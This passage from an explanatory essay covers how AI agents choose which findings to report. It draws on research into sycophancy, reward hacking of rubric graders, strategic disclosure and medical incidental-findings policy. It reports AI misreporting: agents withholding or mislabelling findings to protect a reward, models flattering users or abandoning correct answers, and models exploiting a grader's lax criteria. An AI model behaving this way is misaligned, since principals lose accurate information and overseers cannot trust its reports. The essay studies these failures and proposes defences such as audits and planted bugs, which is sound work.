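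The researchers' full reward withheld most of the credit for a rejection unless the model produced an input that broke the program. An agent has no similar way to prove that a principal doesn't need a finding, but developers could require it to cite the written exclusion or past decision that justified leaving the finding out.

Trainers can also plant defects that the principal would want to know about and penalise the agent for each one it omits. OpenAI used planted bugs in this way to train CriticGPT. But people have to write the defects, and the test detects omissions only for the kinds of defect they planted. The agent may also learn to recognise artificial bugs and report those while withholding real ones. Restoring old vulnerabilities to the code would make the test more realistic, but a model may have memorised them from its training data.

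Instructions can have a similar effect without further training. In a review of Claude Opus 5, CodeRabbit notes that the model follows review instructions literally, so cautiously worded instructions lower its recall.

### Pleasing the principal

When the reward is a person's rating, an agent can raise it by telling that person what they like to hear. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people *sycophancy*. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a major ChatGPT model, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

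OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

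Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. None of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy specifically. User approval therefore misled the company in testing as well as in training. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

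Controlled experiments confirm that people reward this behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of the paper's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they trusted the chatbot more. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher.

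These experiments concerned personal advice, but an agent reporting findings could similarly please people by praising a team's design, or by withdrawing a correct finding as soon as the code's author objects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7%, they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how a bias among the people who compare answers can make a reward model favour agreement over correctness, a preference that training then amplifies.

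An agent still has to listen to objections, because they reveal the principal's priorities. It should believe a maintainer who says the project accepts a certain risk, but run the reproducer again if the maintainer says the crash can't happen. Developers can encourage this by scoring correctness with tests and using the principal's reaction only to score relevance. Some objections don't fit either category. "Nobody uses that option" is a factual claim, but the maintainer probably knows more about it than any test could show.

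### Persuading the principal

An agent can also earn approval by changing the principal's mind about what matters. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed communication between an informed sender and a receiver with different interests, when the sender can send any message without penalty and the receiver can't check it.

In a version of their best-known example, a finding's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to respond at a level that matches the severity, while the sender wants a response that is higher by a fixed amount, b. A receiver who knows this won't take precise claims at face value, so only a few broad severity labels can carry information. The most that can is the largest whole number N for which:

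2N(N − 1)b < 1

If the bias b is 0.02, five labels can carry information. If b is 0.1, only two can, and the higher one covers every severity from 0.3 to 1. If b is 0.25 or more, the labels give the receiver no information. All four of curl's levels can be informative only if b is below about 0.04. Even a small bias towards getting attention can therefore make fine distinctions useless. A principal who doesn't know about the bias is even worse off, because they take the labels literally.

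Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding only claims that the receiver can confirm with a test. But an agent can still mislead by choosing which true facts to include. For example, it might demonstrate that an attacker can take over a machine but leave out that the attacker first needs an administrator's password. Requiring the agent to state who can attack, with what access and under which settings, would make this omission harder, but it would also give the principal more to read and check.

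A persuasive but wrong report wastes more time than an obviously bad one. Stenberg wrote that his team could dismiss the worst reports within minutes, while a long, good-looking one could take a long time to debunk. Delaying the ratings, as in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, therefore weakens the incentive to persuade as well as the incentive to flatter. But the agent has to wait for its reward, and it will still be rewarded for persuasion whenever nobody discovers the truth.

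### Learning the grader's taste

People can't rate every attempt an agent makes in training, so developers often use a model as the grader. The agent may then learn to get high grades from that model instead of satisfying the people it works for. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions while another model graded its answers against written criteria. Three stronger models checked the grades.

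The researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, all three stronger models rejected a growing share of this new credit during training, rising from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The grader often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied a claim, or was on roughly the right subject. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

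A stronger grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered their relevance by 1.10 and their conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to including something, and less than 9% went to being accurate or leaving something out.

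A rubric that lists the problems a good report should contain would probably encourage similar padding. Developers could add criteria such as "does not report attacks that the threat model excludes", but they can't list every way to waste a reader's time. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria but did not test them.

Another defence is to keep changing which criteria the grader rewards. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random selection of criteria at each training step. They graded all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the answers could be compared fairly. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that never supplied the reward scored the model on a separate set of questions. The table shows the judge's average scores for the largest model over the last third of training.

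| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The method requires no extra grading, but it only slows the decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without the method and 16.4 points with it, when the grader ignored half the criteria. The peak scores were similar with and without the method, so stopping training at the peak would have achieved most of the benefit. But to find the peak, developers have to pay for an independent judge, and the one in this study cost 20 times as much as the grader.

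Developers could also check for gaming by giving their grader a harmless preference, such as one for a certain phrase, during a short trial run. If the agent starts using the phrase everywhere, it is probably learning the grader's other preferences too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CHERRL, a test environment that gives a model grader known biases to study how training exploits them.

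### How far the defences have been tested

Researchers have tested parts of most of these defences, but usually on tasks other than choosing findings.

| Defence | Closest test | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the outcome | Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot | Does it work when outcomes take months or stay hidden? |
| Separate severity assessor | Feng and colleagues, on bounty reports | Does it stop an agent from learning to exaggerate? |
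| Planted findings | CriticGPT, on short pieces of code | Will agents learn to recognise the plants? |
| Changing the grader's criteria | Yang and colleagues, on medical and science answers | Does it help when principals have different priorities? |
| Fixed reporting budget | No direct test | Does it improve what the agent chooses to send? |

Companies already use reporting budgets. Sample instructions in training material from Anthropic tell an AI code reviewer to report at most five "nits" (minor points of style or naming) and give only a count of the rest.

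But a budget can backfire if the reward is wrong. In the example with ten trivial findings and one serious one, an agent that is rewarded for acceptances and can report everything sends all eleven, and the principal gains 3.9 hours. If the developers limit it to ten findings, it drops the serious one, which is the least likely to be accepted, and the principal loses 1.1 hours.

A limit of five that applies only to trivial findings works better. The agent sends five of them and the serious one, for a gain of 4.45 hours. But it could evade the limit by labelling a sixth spelling mistake as important, so someone has to check the labels. If a false label brings an extra 0.9 acceptances on average and people check one label in ten, the penalty for each false label they catch has to exceed nine acceptances for false labelling to lower the agent's expected reward. A penalty that large would also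 fall on honest mistakes, and the agent might respond by reporting less.

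## When to report a finding outside the stated priorities

An agent that stays silent to protect its score is gaming its reward, but an agent can also withhold too much while working as its developers intended. Suppose it has learned that a team ignores a certain kind of finding. It leaves out the next one because it correctly predicts that the team would ignore it, even though the team would have wanted it if someone had explained why it mattered. More data on the team's reactions won't prevent this *over-filtering*, because those reactions depend on the team's current beliefs, and the finding might have shown that one of them was wrong.

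### Why the principal didn't ask

Suppose a company tells an agent to ignore attacks that start inside its office network. The agent then finds that anyone on that network can read the files on one server. Whether the agent should report this depends on why the company gave the instruction.

| Reason for the instruction | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't care | The server holds only published brochures | Leave the finding out |
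| Nobody thought of it | The company has since moved customers' files there | Report it briefly and ask about similar findings |
| The company is mistaken | It thinks only staff can use the network, but the visitors' wifi connects to it | Report the wifi connection first |
| Someone would rather not hear | A manager would have to delay a release | Follow rules that the company set beforehand |

An agent can sometimes tell whether an excluded finding is worth reporting by testing the assumption behind the exclusion. For example, a company might exclude flaws in an internal server because it assumes visitors can't use its network. If they can, that fact matters more than the server flaw, because it affects everything else the company excluded for the same reason.

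The possibility that the company is mistaken also changes the reporting rule. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the company would dismiss the flaw, which takes 3 hours to check and would be worth 200 hours if it mattered. On that prediction alone, the report is worth 2 hours on average, less than the time needed to check it, so the agent should stay silent. But if one in twenty such dismissals rests on a false belief that the report would correct, the average rises to about 12 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why a confident prediction of rejection isn't enough to justify silence about something serious.

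The decision is harder when someone has said they don't want to hear about extra findings. In *Ethical values supporting the disclosure of incidental and secondary findings*, genetics professionals suggest that some patients decline extra results because they fear the distress, while others just want a diagnosis and consider the rest a side issue. Patients who decline take on most of the risk themselves, but a manager who declines may be passing it on to customers, so the manager's wish should carry less weight.

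### Medicine's list of exceptions

Medicine has dealt with this problem for years. A laboratory that reads a patient's genome to explain one illness can find signs of others in the same data. An *incidental finding* is one found by accident, while a *secondary finding* is one the laboratory deliberately looks for even though it is unrelated to the reason for the test. Studies identify secondary findings in 1% to 6% of people, according to Miller, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations for reporting of secondary findings in clinical exome and genome sequencing*.

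Since 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) has published a list of genes whose harmful variants laboratories should report whatever the test was for. The list began with 56 genes and now has 84. ACMG members and other professional bodies can nominate a gene paired with a disease. A working group, including geneticists, cardiologists, a bioethicist and a patient advocate, reviews the evidence and votes, and the college's board approves the result. The group looks for conditions in which an established treatment or precaution can prevent serious illness or death, and weighs that benefit against the worry and testing that a report can cause. Laboratories should never report variants whose effect is uncertain.

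Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues (2025), in *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings in clinical exome*, explain the group's latest decisions, which include these:

| Gene | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| CYP27A1 | Added | Early treatment can prevent neurological damage and early death |
| ABCD1 | Added, but not for people who also have a normal copy | Early treatment works for a severe brain disease, but people with a normal copy mostly risk a condition that doctors can't treat |
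| RUNX1 | Refused | Nobody has shown that screening carriers for cancer helps |
| GCK | Refused | It causes mildly high blood sugar that needs no treatment |
| ADA2 | Postponed | Carriers of two harmful copies would need lifelong treatment, and nobody knows how many would fall ill without it |

The decision on RUNX1 shows that severity alone doesn't qualify a gene. In one study of affected families, 62% had a blood cancer, but the group saw little evidence that doctors could do anything useful with an early warning.

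The list lacks a record of outcomes, a weakness that an agent's developers could easily repeat. Without such a record, a list of exceptions tends to get longer. Miller and colleagues recall that the 2013 statement asked for a national registry of what happened to people who received these results. No such registry exists, and the list has grown while few genes have been removed.

### The dispute over opting out

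In 2012 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) said that patients should be able to decline secondary findings. In 2013 it withdrew that choice, so patients who needed sequencing had to accept the search too. It restored the opt-out in 2014 after strong objections, and in 2015 it ruled that patients must accept or decline the whole list. Wolf (2017) traces this history in *The Continuing Evolution of Ethical Standards for Genomic Sequencing in Clinical Care* and argues that laboratories should search only if the patient actively agrees. Her main reasons are that nobody has shown that routine searching benefits the population, and that the all-or-nothing rule prevents patients from asking about cancer but not heart disease.

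In *Genetic incidental findings*, Vayena and Tasioulas (2013) defended the version with no opt-out. They argued that autonomy means choosing among worthwhile options, and that a warning about a treatable disease adds such options. In their view, critics had not shown that ignorance was a worthwhile option. As a practical concession, they would still let patients decline the details after learning that findings exist.

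Most patients seem to want the information. In *Analysis of informed consent forms of patients undergoing cancer genetic testing*, 98.4% of the 3,649 people who answered the question wanted secondary findings. That supports reporting by default, but Wolf's objection still applies to the other 57 people and to those who would have accepted only part of the list.

Letting people choose which classes of findings they hear about is easier to defend in software than in genetic testing. The ACMG considered it impractical to let patients choose among genes, but an agent can describe a handful of classes in a few lines. It should ask before it starts searching, because asking whether the team wants to hear about exposed passwords after finding one largely reveals the finding.

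### What follow-up costs

Imaging studies show what happens when people receive more of these findings. UK Biobank, a large British health study, scans volunteers for research. If the radiographer operating the scanner happens to notice something worrying, a radiologist checks it. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) compared this process with one in which radiologists reviewed every scan from the first 1,000 people.

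| Result | Light filter | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| People with a possibly serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 5 | 21 |
| No serious diagnosis confirmed | 13 | 158 |

The full review caught 16 additional serious conditions, but it also sent 145 more people to their doctors over findings that didn't prove serious, about nine for each extra diagnosis. Twelve people without a serious diagnosis had invasive procedures, as did 11 people with one. UK Biobank kept the light filter. Gibson and colleagues consider that justifiable for a research study that doesn't offer medical care and relies on a public health service for follow-up. A hospital might reasonably decide otherwise. The figures don't show how many of the 16 people benefited from an early diagnosis.

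How often a suspicious scan led to the discovery of a serious condition depended heavily on the part of the body. Of 67 people whose only suspicious scan was of the heart, 13 had a serious condition, compared with 3 of 68 for the trunk. An agent should likewise set a separate reporting threshold for each class of finding.

The cost of follow-up also varies widely. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* reports on 15 people whose follow-up cost an average of 2,999 Swiss francs each. The median was 771 francs, and the average was so much higher because one person's liver lesion accounted for 78% of the total. The checking cost in an agent's reporting rule should therefore cover the whole investigation a finding may set off, as well as the time it takes to read the finding.

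In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 American doctors about the chains of tests that follow an incidental finding. About 91% had seen such a chain uncover an important, treatable problem, and 94% had seen one that did not. Of those who investigated further in their most recent case, 31% did so partly because they feared a lawsuit. A software team may feel similar pressure once it has a written warning on file, so even a report it would rather ignore can take up its time.

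### True reports that mislead

Leaving findings out can mislead a principal even if every sentence in the report is true. Economists study this as *verifiable disclosure*, in which someone can withhold facts but can't lie. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer orders more. If the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, and disclosing it takes no money or effort, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters.

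To see why, suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or better would gain by proving their quality. Buyers would then expect a silent seller to have a 3, the average of 1 to 5, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would prove theirs too. This continues until only the seller with a 1 has no reason to speak.

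Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two assumptions behind this result: that the seller always has the information and buyers know it, and that disclosure is free. The first fails for an agent's report because, if the report doesn't mention a module, the principal can't tell whether the agent found nothing there, withheld something or never looked. The second fails because every finding takes time to read.

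Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A buyer who understands this assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported, but other buyers may be badly misled. An agent that ran 40 tests on a new product and described only the five most successful would create the same false impression, even if everything it said were true.

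A short report that states how the agent chose its findings works better than one that discloses everything, because anyone who wanted to hide a damaging fact could bury it in a long report. If a team knows it is reading the five most serious findings, it also knows that the agent considered none of the omitted findings more serious than the fifth. That inference fails if the agent first removed findings as out of scope without telling the team.

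### One bug, three recipients

Even experts with the same data disagree about what to report, so a patient's report can depend on where the test takes place. In *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions*, Taxer, Wimmer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 specialists in inherited cancer risk from 15 European countries. About 31% said their institutions reported findings from all 81 genes then on the ACMG list, 41% reported only some, and 26% reported none. Those who reported only some often said they specialised in cancer or had no guidelines for monitoring the other conditions.

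Software has similar differences. Take the corrupted disk image described earlier, which crashes the Linux kernel when someone mounts it:

| Recipient | What it has to decide | What the report should put first |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel project | How to correct the code | The faulty code, a reproducer and a tested fix |
| Distributor | Whether this is a vulnerability in its own system | The affected releases, and whether they mount USB sticks automatically |
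| Administrator | How to protect particular machines today | Which machines strangers can reach, and how to turn off automatic mounting |

The facts are the same in all three reports, but the severity may differ. An agent should therefore keep one record of the evidence and write a separate summary for each recipient, rather than forward the kernel project's assessment to an administrator.

Recipients can also have conflicting interests. If the agent works for a distributor that decides not to fix the bug, the administrators bear the risk. The agent should tell the distributor who is exposed and leave any wider announcement to a person, because the agent may have misjudged the bug and nobody can take back a published vulnerability. A better remedy within one company is to decide in advance that certain findings go to the security team as well as to the manager who asked for the review, so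 that a manager under pressure to release can't block them alone.

### A workable design

An agent can combine these ideas in a report with three parts, and the team can check it with regular audits.

- **A short main list.** It contains the findings that pass the reporting rule, with the most important first and a suggested next step for each. In the survey by Ganguli and colleagues, 66.5% of doctors thought that evidence-based next steps on test reports would limit the harm from incidental findings, more than chose any other remedy.
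- **A count of withheld findings by class.** For example, the agent might list "31 crashes that need administrator access, 12 problems in test code", with a link to the details. This resembles the proposal by Vayena and Tasioulas to tell patients that findings exist without giving the details. It takes seconds to read, and a team that didn't expect a class can open it. But a count can't show that one of the 31 crashes is unlike the others.
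- **A section for serious harm, whatever the scope.** UK Biobank's test is whether a condition, if confirmed, would carry "a real prospect of seriously threatening life span" or would substantially affect major body functions or quality of life. A software team could write an equivalent, such as "any demonstrated way for an outsider to read customers' files".

Without the word "demonstrated", the exception could let in everything the filter removed, because language models tend to overrate severity. Borderline cases can go to the security team privately, as the kernel's maintainers advise. The team should record what it did about each exception and drop classes that never lead to action. The ACMG can't easily do this without its registry.

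The team should also check that it understands its own settings. About a quarter of the UK Biobank volunteers who answered a questionnaire wrongly believed they could choose whether to hear about a serious finding.

### Auditing what the agent withheld

To find out whether the filter discards too much, someone has to read a random sample of what it withheld. Suppose an agent withholds 1,000 findings, and the team reads 100 of them and wishes it had received none. If the share of misses among all the withheld findings is m, the chance of such a clean sample is about:

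(1 − m)¹⁰⁰

When m is 3%, this chance is just under 5%, so a clean sample rules out a miss rate of 3% (30 findings) or more at 95% confidence. The exact limit is slightly lower because the team has already read a tenth of the pile, but as many as 28 of the withheld findings could still be misses. Like EVIDENT's record of losing none of 40 bugs, a clean sample only puts an upper limit on the filter's miss rate.

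Twenty-eight misses out of 1,000 could be most of what the team wanted. If the main list held 10 wanted findings, the agent would have reported only about a quarter of the total. UK Biobank's light filter, for example, missed serious conditions in only 16 of the 982 people it cleared (1.6%), but those were 76% of all the serious conditions that the full review found. A random audit of 100 of the cleared people would have had about an 18% chance of including none of the 16.

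To rule out 10 or more misses at the same confidence, the team would have to read about 260 of the 1,000 findings, which at half an hour each would take 130 hours instead of 50. It is usually better to concentrate on the classes where a miss would do the most harm than to enlarge the sample. If 40 of the withheld findings concern memory errors, the team could read all 40 and a random 60 of the rest. If they found no misses, the miss rate among the other 960 could still be as high as about 5%, but those misses should matter less.

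The people who read the sample shouldn't know what the agent decided. In the UK Biobank comparison, radiographers and radiologists didn't see each other's opinions. A team can do something similar by mixing withheld findings with reported ones and removing the labels. At least one reader should come from outside the team, because a reader who shares the team's mistaken belief about the office network will reject the same findings again.

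An audit also covers only findings that the agent recorded. If the agent didn't examine the office network because the instructions excluded it, the audit has no findings from that network to sample. The agent's report should therefore list the areas it didn't search as well as the findings it held back.
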